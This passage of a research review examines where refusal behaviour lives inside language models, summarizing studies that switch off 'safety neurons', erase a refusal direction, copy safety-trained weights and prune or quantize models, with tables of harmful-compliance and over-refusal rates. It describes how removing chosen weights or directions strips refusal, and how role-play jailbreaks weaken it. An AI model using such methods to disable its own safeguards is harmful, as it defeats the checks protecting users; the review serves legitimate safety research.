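| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% | 36.5% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% | 51.4% | 50.3% |

General ability, measured as the average score on a broad knowledge test and a school mathematics test, fell by no more than 3 points. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the top-ranked weights for refusal are vital for general ability. Zhao and colleagues didn't exclude neurons that ordinary tasks also needed, so we might expect general ability to collapse here too. The two studies scored importance differently and removed units of different sizes, which may explain the contrast.

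As the researchers switched off more of the safety neurons, compliance with harmful requests rose little at first and then jumped. The earlier worked example showed the same pattern, with many small contributions adding up to a score with a threshold. Refusal may therefore depend on a small set of neurons but be spread across that set.

In Llama 2 7B Chat, 77 percent of the safety neurons were in the attention layers. Switching off those in the first ten of the model's 32 blocks made refusal break down almost completely. Elluru and colleagues, by contrast, traced refusal in a vision-language model mainly to the middle blocks.

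The neurons also depended on the language of the request. The sets for any two of English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese usually overlapped by less than 30 percent, so a count based on English requests alone would miss many neurons that support refusal in other languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that languages with more such neurons tended to be safer. Disabling these neurons in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, raised average harmful compliance across languages by 25.85 percent, while disabling random neurons had little effect.

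Zhao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training only the safety neurons of a Llama 2 7B model that had not yet had any safety training. After training on 50 examples of refusals, the model's average compliance with harmful requests fell from 98.8 to 5.3 percent. Training a small set of neurons can thus be enough to teach a model to refuse, but ordinary safety training changes many more weights and may not store refusal as compactly.

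Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test of sufficiency in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They gave three models safety training and found the MLP neurons whose activations changed most. They copied those neurons' activations from each safety-trained model into the version from before that training as it wrote its answers. Copying the activations of 20,000 neurons reproduced over 90 percent of the improvement in safety, while copying those of 20,000 random neurons had no effect. The 20,000 made up 5.7 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama 2 7B, 4.4 percent in Mistral 7B and 2.9 percent in Gemma 7B.

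Each MLP neuron in Llama 2 7B has about 12,300 weights, so 20,000 of them contain about 246 million, close to 4 percent of the model. But the safety training in this study could only rescale activations in the MLP layers, so it couldn't have changed the attention layers, where Zhao and colleagues found most of their safety neurons. Chen and colleagues also found that the most important neurons for safety overlapped considerably with those for helpfulness, and that the two behaviours needed different activations from the shared neurons.

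The superficial safety alignment hypothesis may explain such small numbers. According to the hypothesis, safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, which needs few components because the model can already understand the request. Its proponents sorted a model's components by whether refusal, general ability, both or neither depended on them. They classed about 7.5 percent as safety-critical and about 20 percent as redundant. Freezing the safety-critical components preserved refusal during further training, unlike freezing single weights in Llama 2 Chat. They also proposed using the redundant components for safety training, which would interfere less with other abilities.

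*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions that although localized components suggest that some refusal behaviour is modular, they don't show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to the end of the model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the smallest estimate in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* by testing ten recent vision-language models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They counted each separate number in a layer's output as a neuron and found 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01 percent of the total, that helped cause refusal of written requests. When they held these neurons at their average values for harmless requests, refusal fell by 9 to 33 percentage points. Most refusals usually remained, partly because the models had other ways to produce them.

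When the researchers ran the same search for neurons that respond to harmful pictures, they found no more than nine in any model, and changing them had no consistent effect. They conclude that refusal based on pictures is spread out, even though the models process pictures and text in the same network. A single model can therefore encode some kinds of refusal in fewer neurons than other kinds.

These studies counted different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable:

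| Study | Unit counted | Share of units | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | Under 3% | Harmful compliance rose above 90% without them |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows or columns of weights | About 0.5% | Harmful compliance rose to 83–87% without them |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | 2.9–5.7% | Copying their activations restored over 90% of the safety gain |
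| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Single outputs of a layer | Under 0.01% | Refusal fell by 9–33 points when they were held at harmless values |

### The refusal direction

Some of the most striking evidence for concentration concerns activations instead of weights. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's activations just after it had read a request and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

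r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

If x is the list of activations for a new request and r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, then s = x · r̂ measures how strongly the request pushes the model towards refusal. The researchers calculated a direction for each layer and several token positions, then kept the one that affected refusal most. When they erased this direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, such as a question about the physical benefits of yoga.

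A single direction can thus control refusal, but many weights may still contribute to it. In the earlier example, the total score was a single number whether it came from ten weights or 10,000. The value of s is a similar total, because every attention and MLP layer adds its output to the token's running list of numbers.

Each layer's contribution is itself a sum over many weights. If W is the matrix that produces an MLP layer's output and a is the list of its neurons' activations, the layer adds

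Σ r̂ᵢ × Wᵢⱼ × aⱼ, summed over every i and j,

to s. In Llama 2 7B, this matrix has 45 million weights, and the matching attention matrix has 17 million. Over all 32 blocks, that makes about 2 billion weights, or nearly 30 percent of the model, that can write directly to the refusal direction. The remaining weights affect it indirectly by changing the activations. The existence of the direction doesn't tell us whether a few of these weights do most of the work or millions share it.

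Arditi and colleagues began to answer this in the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They measured how much each attention head and MLP layer added to the refusal direction, then examined the eight heads that added the most, all from five neighbouring layers. This suggests that refusal is somewhat concentrated, at least in this small model, but each attention head still contains many weights.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified groups of up to five independent directions that, alone or in combination, controlled refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of tasks the model can't perform. The directions for different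 kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

Strengthening any of the 11 directions still had almost the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording and tone of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Refusal in activations is therefore more complex than a single direction, but still simple compared with the thousands of dimensions available.

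### Do different tests find the same weights?

If a model had a fixed set of safety-critical weights, different collections of harmful requests should lead researchers to roughly the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, using published methods to list the safety-critical weights found with each of ten collections. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights on every list by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 100 weights with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

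The table gives the results for four models per method. The last column leaves out weights or neurons that also ranked high for ordinary requests:

| Method | Overlap among ten lists | Overlap without shared general-ability weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, main score | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wei and colleagues, Wanda score | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |

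So the weights that seem to matter only for refusal vary the most from one collection to another. With both scores for single weights, collections on similar kinds of harm also tended to produce more similar lists than collections on different kinds, such as drugs and cybercrime. Li, Su and colleagues also tried a method that assigns safety to a few consecutive layers, but couldn't reproduce its final step.

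They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. Their measure is strict, however, because a weight has to appear on all ten lists to count as shared. Two random lists, each covering 3 percent of a model's weights, would overlap by only about 0.015, and ten random lists would have almost nothing in common. Values of 0.15 or more therefore suggest a real shared core, plus weights that depend on the test data. They also didn't test whether removing the weights found with one collection weakens refusal of the requests in another.

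In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) used a different method to look for a separate safety region. They identified the main patterns in Δ, the weight changes from safety training. They then trained five small Llama and Qwen models further, either on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight changes that followed those patterns.

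Changes along these patterns were unusually effective for both harmful behaviour and mathematics, whereas patterns specific to safety should have affected harmful behaviour more. Removing the same patterns from a mixture of mathematics and harmful training made the model learn less of both. The researchers conclude that safety training changes a model along the same patterns by which it easily learns most things. Their experiments concern further training, so they show how hard it is to separate refusal from other abilities, but they don't measure how many weights refusal needs.

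### What "3 percent" means

Wei and colleagues compared ways of removing up to 3 percent of the weights and found that refusal could disappear within that limit. The 3 percent figure is the limit used in their comparison, not a natural boundary inside the model. When they combined the harmful requests with jailbreaks, removing less than 1 percent was enough. The 3 percent figure also comes from one family of models, released in 2023, and from one definition of safety, which was refusing plainly harmful instructions in English.

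The 3 percent figure measures how many well-chosen weights are enough to break refusal. That can be far fewer than the number that support it, so some of the other 97 percent may also contribute. Suppose that 500 million weights in a 7-billion-weight model support refusal equally, and that refusal fails once 40 percent of them are removed, as in the earlier worked example. Someone who knew exactly which weights these were could stop the model from refusing by removing 200 million of them, or 2.9 percent of the model's weights. Refusal would then look concentrated in about 3 percent of the weights, even though all 500 million contributed equally.

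The results are evidence against the most extreme form of diffuse encoding, in which every weight supports refusal equally. In that case, removing a chosen 3 percent of the weights would weaken refusal no more than removing a random 3 percent. It would lower the refusal score by only 3 percent, which could stop refusals only if the score had been barely high enough for the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found a large difference between the effects of removing chosen neurons and random ones. Refusal therefore depends much more on some parts of the network than on others, but those parts may still contain tens or hundreds of millions of weights.

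## What restraint is left when those weights are removed?

When researchers disrupt the wording of a model's refusals, the model often still declines to help. They have also removed much of a model's ability to write harmful answers while leaving it able to refuse. The wording of refusals, the decision to refuse and the ability to write harmful answers depend on partly different weights, so estimates of the number of "safety weights" depend on which of the three a study measures.

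### Refusing in different words

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the neurons that most affect how Qwen3-4B begins its answer to a harmful request. The first word usually settles the matter: "Sorry" tends to lead to a refusal and "Sure" to compliance. For each request, the researchers calculated

F = (average score of refusal words) − (average score of compliance words),

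where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. A positive F means the model will probably refuse. This prediction matched the actual answer for 94 to 100 percent of harmful prompts in three model families.

The researchers compared neurons' activity on pairs of similar prompts to pick out 50 of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons, or 0.014 percent. Most were in the last fifth of the network. Switching them off lowered F by 64 percent on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57 percent on 200 others. Switching off 50 random neurons changed F by 0.2 percent.

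The researchers then gave the altered model 520 harmful prompts. Its answers changed form in 80 percent of cases, but it complied only three times, each time with disclaimers. In 296 cases, the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, and still gave no useful instructions. Seven answers to suicide-related prompts became firmer refusals.

Another 96 answers were unclear. Some opened with the title of an article or the first lines of a story before changing course. Even if we counted all 96 as harmful, there would be 99 harmful answers out of 520, or 19 percent, so most of the restraint remained.

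A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict this. With the same 50 neurons off, the model switched to "compliance" on 12 of 14 prompts that the original model had refused. However, the researchers generated only 60 tokens per answer, and most of the 12 were probably warnings, which the larger test counted separately. The same change can therefore appear to destroy refusal or barely affect harmful compliance, depending on how researchers sort the answers.

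This matters for any study that searches for stock phrases, including the one behind the 3 percent estimate for Llama 2 Chat. Arditi and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring refusal phrases and harmful content separately. The problem is growing as refusals become more varied. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 percent of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical, while newer models use more varied wording and give reasons.

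### Warnings from before safety training

Liu and colleagues also switched off more neurons. The warnings continued with 500 off, and with more than 200 off, the model sometimes used facts to argue against a harmful premise. The researchers attribute both behaviours to knowledge from pretraining. They call the factual arguments indestructible under the conditions they tested, but with 1,000 neurons off, the model switched to complying with all 14 prompts in the smaller test. Nobody classified those answers as finely as the 520, so it is unclear how many gave real help.

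Results from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, offer some support for the idea that part of the restraint comes from pretraining. The model already leaned slightly towards refusal before instruction and safety training, with an F of about 4, which rose to about 16 afterwards. The largest weight changes between the two versions were all in the attention layers, not in the 50 MLP neurons that mattered most for refusal. Liu and colleagues conclude that training directed signals towards existing neurons.

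If so, refusal may depend on different weights from the ones that safety training changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes at similar rates in attention and MLP matrices, but they counted much smaller changes. Many small changes to MLP weights could also have a combined effect, and Liu and colleagues' comparison would have missed them.

### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Liu and colleagues found that the effect of switching off 50 neurons varied greatly between models:

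| Model | Fall in F |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% |

They describe refusal as concentrated in Qwen, spread out in Llama and shielded in Gemma. In Qwen3-4B, MLP neurons near the end of the network supply much of the refusal signal, so removing a few has a large effect. In Llama, more of the signal builds up in earlier blocks and travels forward in each token's running list of numbers, bypassing the later MLP layers. Gemma 2 rescales each layer's output before adding it to the list. Its earlier MLP neurons carry a refusal signal, but the attention layers seem to cancel it before the model produces its first word.

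These labels fit particular models better than whole families. Gemma 3 behaved like Llama, while Gemma 4 behaved like Gemma 2. The five Qwen models compared also differed widely in how much of the signal came from their last layer, and these differences followed the version of safety training more closely than model size.

Part of the contrast comes from the search method. In Llama-3.2-3B, 50 neurons chosen by a different ranking method lowered F by 49 percent, while those chosen by Liu and colleagues' own ranking lowered it by 34 percent in the same comparison. Gemma's refusal can also be weakened, as Li, Zhang and colleagues showed in Gemma-4-31B, among other models.

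Li, Zhang and colleagues also had to search each model up to three times. After they disabled the neurons found in one search, other neurons could partly replace them, and only a new search would reveal these. A single search therefore undercounts the neurons in any model with such backups.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still fulfil it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B: one that tracks whether a request is harmful, and the refusal direction. The two were most alike around block 12 of 32 and almost unrelated in the later blocks. They found the same structure in five model families.

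Jailbreaks that asked the model to play a character weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, while those that reworded the request did the opposite. In both cases, the harmfulness signal became strong again while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to prevent it.

Kadadekar's quantized models may have failed similarly. Measuring both signals in those models would show whether they had stopped recognizing harm or still recognized it but complied anyway.

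According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a model's decision to refuse seems to depend on a narrow representation of harm rather than on the broader moral knowledge the model uses to judge right and wrong. In four model architectures, activations at the point of decision varied along about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. However, the paper tested cause and effect in only one model.

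The reason a model gives for refusing is also separate from whether it refuses. Joad and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma-2-9B so that its refusals of 50 harmful prompts cited a lack of ability 26 times, up from 6. The model still refused almost every prompt.

### Copying safety training into a twin model

Removing weights shows which ones a model needs to refuse. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) asked which weights are enough to make a model refuse. They used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same structure, but one had received safety training that the other had not. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model and counted the resulting refusals.

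One pair used the Qwen architecture and had 28 layers, and the other used Llama 3.1 8B and had 32. For each of three collections of harmful requests, the researchers kept 30 that the safety-trained model refused and its twin answered. The table shows how many of the 30 the twin refused after each change:

| Weights copied | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
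|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Copying MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying attention weights in every test. In a larger check on the Qwen pair, copying MLP weights produced 61 refusals out of 100, and copying attention weights produced 8. But MLP layers hold about seven times as many weights as attention layers in the Qwen pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair, so copying them transfers much more of the model.

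Transferring the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The Qwen twin refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts after receiving them, compared with 2 after receiving the attention weights. The safety-trained model had already wrongly refused all of these prompts, so 33 percent isn't the twin's usual rate of over-refusal. The result still suggests that correct and mistaken refusals rely on many of the same weights.

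The researchers then divided the MLP layers into groups of four. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever group restored the most refusals. In all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and test, they picked layers 8 to 11 first.

This evidence for a single location is weaker than it sounds. On SGXSTest, five groups tied in the Qwen pair, and no group alone restored any refusals in the Llama pair. The researchers settled these ties by counting other safe answers. In the larger check, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals out of 100, only two more than the next best group. Copying the whole second half of the Qwen model restored 44 refusals, while copying the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, restored 24.

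### Why the contributions don't add up

A simple count of safety weights fails because weights and layers don't make fixed contributions that can be measured one at a time and added up. In the Llama pair, when the researchers copied the eight groups of MLP layers one at a time, the refusals totaled 3, 0 and 1 on the three tests. When they copied all eight together, the twin refused 21, 4 and 17 requests.

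A threshold could produce this pattern. In the earlier worked example, a model refuses when its score reaches 6. If eight groups of layers each added 1 to the score, copying only one group would not restore refusal at all, while copying six would restore it completely. Each group would look unimportant when tested alone, although all eight contributed equally.

The measured importance of a group therefore depends on what else is already in place. If S is the set of groups copied so far and R(S) is the number of refusals they restore, adding group b is worth

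R(S with b) − R(S).

In the Llama pair, copying only layers 20 to 23 added 0 refusals on TwinPrompt. Copying them last added 9, raising the total from 12 to 21. Neither number is the true importance of those layers, and ranking layers by one measure would give a different list of safety weights than ranking them by the other.

Attention and MLP weights also depend on each other. On SGXSTest, the safety-trained Llama model refused all 30 requests. Copying all its MLP weights into the other model of the pair restored 4 refusals, and copying all its attention weights restored none. Most of the refusals must have needed both kinds of weight together, or the few weights that belong to neither.

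In five of the six searches, adding a group lowered the number of refusals at least once. In the Qwen pair, for example, refusals on TwinPrompt fell from 24 to 19 when the researchers added the last group. A threshold can't explain this, because adding a positive contribution never lowers a total. Perhaps each layer learned to work with its safety-trained neighbours, so when trained and untrained layers are mixed, some receive unfamiliar activations. The image encoders with skipped layers had a similar problem.

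The fall from 24 to 19 could also be due to chance. The models chose their words partly at random, and if we treat the answers as independent samples, the fall is only about 1.5 standard errors. In the larger check, the last group lowered refusals from 64 to 61, which chance could easily explain. The jump from 3 refusals to 21 is much stronger evidence that the contributions don't simply add up.

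### The weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that let a model write a harmful answer once it has failed to refuse. They collected harmful answers from models whose refusal they had disabled, then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. They left out any weight that ranked high for ordinary instructions and set the remaining top-ranked weights to zero.

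The set made up between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights, thousands of times fewer than the estimated 3 percent for refusal. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, counting both willingness and useful detail. The table shows the effects on two of their three main models. They bypassed refusal to measure harmfulness, wrong warnings and explanations, because the models would otherwise have declined many of these prompts:

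| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: before | After | Qwen2.5 14B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average on language tests | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

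The models lost most of their ability to write harmful answers and about 4 or 5 points of general ability, with the largest drop in following instructions. They could still explain why a request was harmful, though less well. Llama became much worse at recognizing harmless requests, and it refused 70 percent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2 percent. The Qwen models answered most of these questions but often apologized first.

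When Orgad and colleagues removed these weights and also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with repetitive or meaningless text. Further training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer such requests, so they had not forgotten the subject matter.

The same weights seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Removing those found using requests for malicious software also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. The same method couldn't isolate factual knowledge, because removing the weights for trivia answers damaged other abilities roughly in proportion. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) also removed weights linked to unsafe output and reduced a vision-language model's share of unsafe answers to below 2 percent.

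### How safety training changes the ability to do harm

The ability to write harmful answers was easier to isolate in safety-trained models than in pretrained ones. With a loss of at most 5 points in trivia accuracy, Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmfulness by 92 percent in the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48 percent in the pretrained version. The difference was small for Qwen2.5 14B (96 versus 94 percent), perhaps because its pretraining data already contained examples of refusal.

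They also followed OLMo 3 7B through its stages of training. When they disabled refusal and allowed a loss of up to 10 points, they could reduce harmfulness by 39 percent after supervised training, 94 percent after preference training with DPO and 96 percent after reinforcement learning. In Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, they could reduce it by only 40 percent.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training adds refusals and also concentrates the crucial steps in writing harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights. The OLMo results fit this conclusion well, but each stage also increased the total amount of training, so they don't prove that DPO was the cause. The results also depended on model size. The researchers couldn't separate the ability to write harmful answers in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and separating it at 7 billion had serious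 drawbacks.

### If the ability to do harm is compact

These results suggest that a model's ability to give harmful answers can depend on far fewer weights than refusal does, but the weights behind refusal are concentrated in a narrower band of layers. Orgad and colleagues could remove refusal as effectively by changing weights in only five to seven consecutive blocks, or 11 to 16 percent of each model's depth, as by changing them across the whole model. Matching the whole-model result for harmful answers took half of the blocks in Llama, and even half wasn't enough in the two Qwen models.

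Refusal also doesn't depend on a single small set of weights. Orgad and colleagues found that removing either of two sets of weights eliminated most refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets had almost no weights in common, and one was about 2,600 times as large as the other. Refusal therefore depends on more weights than either set contains.

When a model is compressed, its refusal and its harmful ability can therefore fail separately, and the danger is that it loses only its refusal. Nothing about ordinary compression specifically protects the harm-related weights, since Orgad and colleagues chose them partly because they matter little for following ordinary instructions. But the quantized models that complied with requests the original models refused evidently kept enough of the harmful ability.

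Because harmful ability is compact, a developer might also make a model safer by removing the harm-related weights before release, and would then rely less on refusal surviving compression. Orgad and colleagues don't present their method as ready for this use. One drawback is that Llama became less likely to discuss personal finance after they removed the weights.

### Different models or different definitions?

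Researchers disagree about where refusal lies partly because they count different things as refusal. Liu and colleagues switched off neurons that affect a model's opening words, and the models gave almost no harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues removed weights that support refusal more broadly, and the harmfulness of the answers rose to between 0.64 and 0.78. Zhao and colleagues switched off about 35 times as large a share of neurons as Liu and colleagues did, and harmful compliance rose above 80 percent. The studies also used different models, and all three could be right about what they measured.

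The locations support this reading. In Qwen3-4B, the neurons that control wording are near the end of the network, while the blocks that Orgad and colleagues linked to refusal are around the middle or somewhat later. A model's middle blocks may determine whether it refuses, and later blocks may then set the wording.

Other disagreements are harder to explain by differences in definition. Zhao and colleagues found most of Llama 2 Chat's safety neurons in its attention layers, while Zong and colleagues restored far more refusals with MLP weights. Both counted refusals of openly harmful requests, but they used different models and different kinds of test. If attention layers carry a signal that a request is harmful and MLP layers turn that signal into a refusal, removing the attention neurons would stop the refusal, but copying attention weights into a twin model without the matching MLP weights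 would restore little. The training also differed. The safety-trained model in Zong's Qwen pair had learned from only about 15,000 examples, and such short training may change different weights from a developer's full programme.

Elluru and colleagues found that pruning the components most involved in refusal did no more damage than random pruning. This seems to conflict with refusal lying in a few consecutive blocks, but their general pruning method may have kept the critical weights. Orgad and colleagues instead removed weights chosen because refusal depends on them.

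## Why would compression damage refusal more than other abilities?

Ordinary compression methods don't target refusal, but there are four main explanations for why they might damage it more than other abilities. Pruning methods may rank weights using text that contains few harmful requests. Rounding may erase the small weight changes that safety training made. Compression may shift the internal signal that triggers a refusal. Or refusal may depend on the first few words of an answer, which a small error can change. Each explanation has some experimental support, but much of it comes from behaviours other than refusal.

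### Ranking weights with ordinary text

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, the pruning method used in many of the experiments described earlier. Wanda gives each weight a score, S = |w| × ‖x‖, where w is the weight and x is the vector of its inputs over the calibration text. The score is the norm of the change in the neuron's sum over that text if the weight were removed. It doesn't measure the effect of removing the weight on other text.

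Sun and colleagues calibrated with 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. Few web pages ask for help with a crime, so a weight that matters mainly for harmful requests could get a low score. Suppose two weights feed the same neuron, since Wanda compares only weights that do:

| | Size of weight | Input norm, ordinary text | Score | Input norm, harmful prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
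| Weight A | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Weight B | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |

When calibrated on ordinary text, Wanda would prune weight A before weight B, although A matters eight times as much on harmful prompts. Magnitude pruning would remove B first, because B is smaller.

Including a little harmful text in the calibration set would correct the ranking. If the norms refer to equal amounts of text, and a share f of the calibration text consists of harmful prompts, the norm of A's input becomes √((1 − f) × 1² + f × 20²). Replacing two of the 128 passages with harmful prompts raises this norm from 1 to about 2.7, which raises A's score to 0.054, just above B's.

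Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much the choice of text matters. They used Wanda to prune two Llama chat models to 50 percent sparsity, calibrating once with ordinary instructions and once with harmful requests and refusals. They then gave each model 100 other harmful requests, both plainly and with added text designed to get around refusal:

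| Model | Version | Harmful compliance, plain requests | Harmful compliance, added text | Average on five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Original | 16% | 9% | – |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 61.2% |
| | Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | 59.5% |
| | Magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 1% | 1% | – |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% | 61.7% |
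| | Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% | 61.4% |

The plain test left out the markers of Llama's chat format, which may be why the original Llama 2 complied more often there than in the harder test.

On the harder test, calibrating with refusals lowered harmful compliance by 11 points in one model and 9 in the other, with little loss of general ability. Each difference is about two standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain both. But the calibration requests came from the same collection as the test requests, so the benefit might be smaller for unfamiliar kinds of harm.

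Other figures in the table count against this explanation. After Wanda removed half of Llama 2's weights, with ordinary instructions as its calibration text, the model refused plain requests about as often as before. If refusal in Llama 2 depends on the roughly 3 percent of weights that Wei and colleagues identified, most of those weights must have scored in the top half. That is possible because Wei and colleagues excluded only weights that ranked near the top for ordinary answers. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, damaged refusal the most, although it also lowered general ability the most.

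The choice of text also matters when repairing a pruned model. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that deleting whole layers from small language models cut their refusal of unsafe prompts from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent. The researchers then briefly retrained the models. The original Qwen model had refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts and 51 percent of harmless ones, and retraining on a mixture that included safety examples brought back both kinds of refusal. When retrained without safety examples, the model refused 50 percent of unsafe prompts and 6 percent of harmless ones.

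These experiments measured the effect of changing the calibration text. Chhabra and Khalili didn't compare the scores of individual weights, so it is an inference that ordinary text gives refusal weights scores that are too low. Researchers could test this by identifying refusal weights with another method, then computing their Wanda scores using web pages as the calibration text. If those weights scored no lower than others, the explanation would fail. Whatever the result, the explanation can't account for damage from round-to-nearest quantization, which doesn't use calibration text.

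### Small changes and wide gaps

Rounding could instead damage refusal because safety training changes most weights very little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that supervised training usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002. The gap between neighbouring allowed values in a 4-bit format can be several times that size.

Suppose a block of weights runs from −0.08 to 0.08. At 4 bits, the gap between allowed values is 0.16/15, or about 0.0107. If safety training adds 0.001 to a weight, the rounded value changes only if this moves the weight past the midpoint between two allowed values. If the weights are spread evenly across the gaps, this happens to about 9 percent of them (0.001/0.0107). The other 91 percent round to the same value as they would without safety training.

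Compression preserves the average change from training exactly but makes it noisier. Only 9.4 percent of the weights change, but each moves by a whole gap of 0.0107, nearly 11 times the intended 0.001, so the average change is still 0.001. This is why 91 percent of the training isn't lost even though about 91 percent of the weights stay the same.

If n weights contribute equally and independently, the noise in their total, as a share of the intended change, is

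√((g/d − 1)/n),

where g is the gap and d is a training change smaller than the gap. At 8 bits the gap is narrower than the change, so every weight moves by one or two gaps and the noise is lower still:

| Bits | Gap | Weights that round to a new value | Noise over 10,000 weights | Noise over ten weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0006 | 100% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.0107 | 9% | 3% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.0229 | 4% | 5% | 148% |
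| 2 | 0.0533 | 2% | 7% | 229% |

If safety training changes only ten weights, there is a 37 percent chance that all ten round to the same 4-bit values as before the training, which erases its effect completely. If the training is spread across 10,000 weights, nearly all of its effect remains. Rounding is therefore much more likely to damage refusal when it depends on only a few weights.

Yu, Yu and colleagues ran an experiment much like this calculation. They took models trained for mathematics, programming or following instructions, undid a random 90 percent of the weight changes from that training, and multiplied the remaining 10 percent by ten. The models performed about as well as before, and some of the largest did so even with 99 percent of the changes undone. Without the multiplication, undoing just 30 or 40 percent made performance noticeably worse, so the ability seems to depend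 on the average change.

The experiment didn't test refusal, and it left the pretrained weights unchanged, whereas quantization alters those too. Removing a random 10 percent of the full weights, rather than only of the changes from fine-tuning, caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

### How many weights carry the training

Averaging works only if the training is spread across many weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference learning and reinforcement learning leave most weights unchanged, but this count depends on how researchers store and compare the weights. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for training, the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight, so a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is too strict for some weights and too loose for others.

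Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *The Path Not Taken*. They found that reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent for supervised training. When they used larger training steps, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

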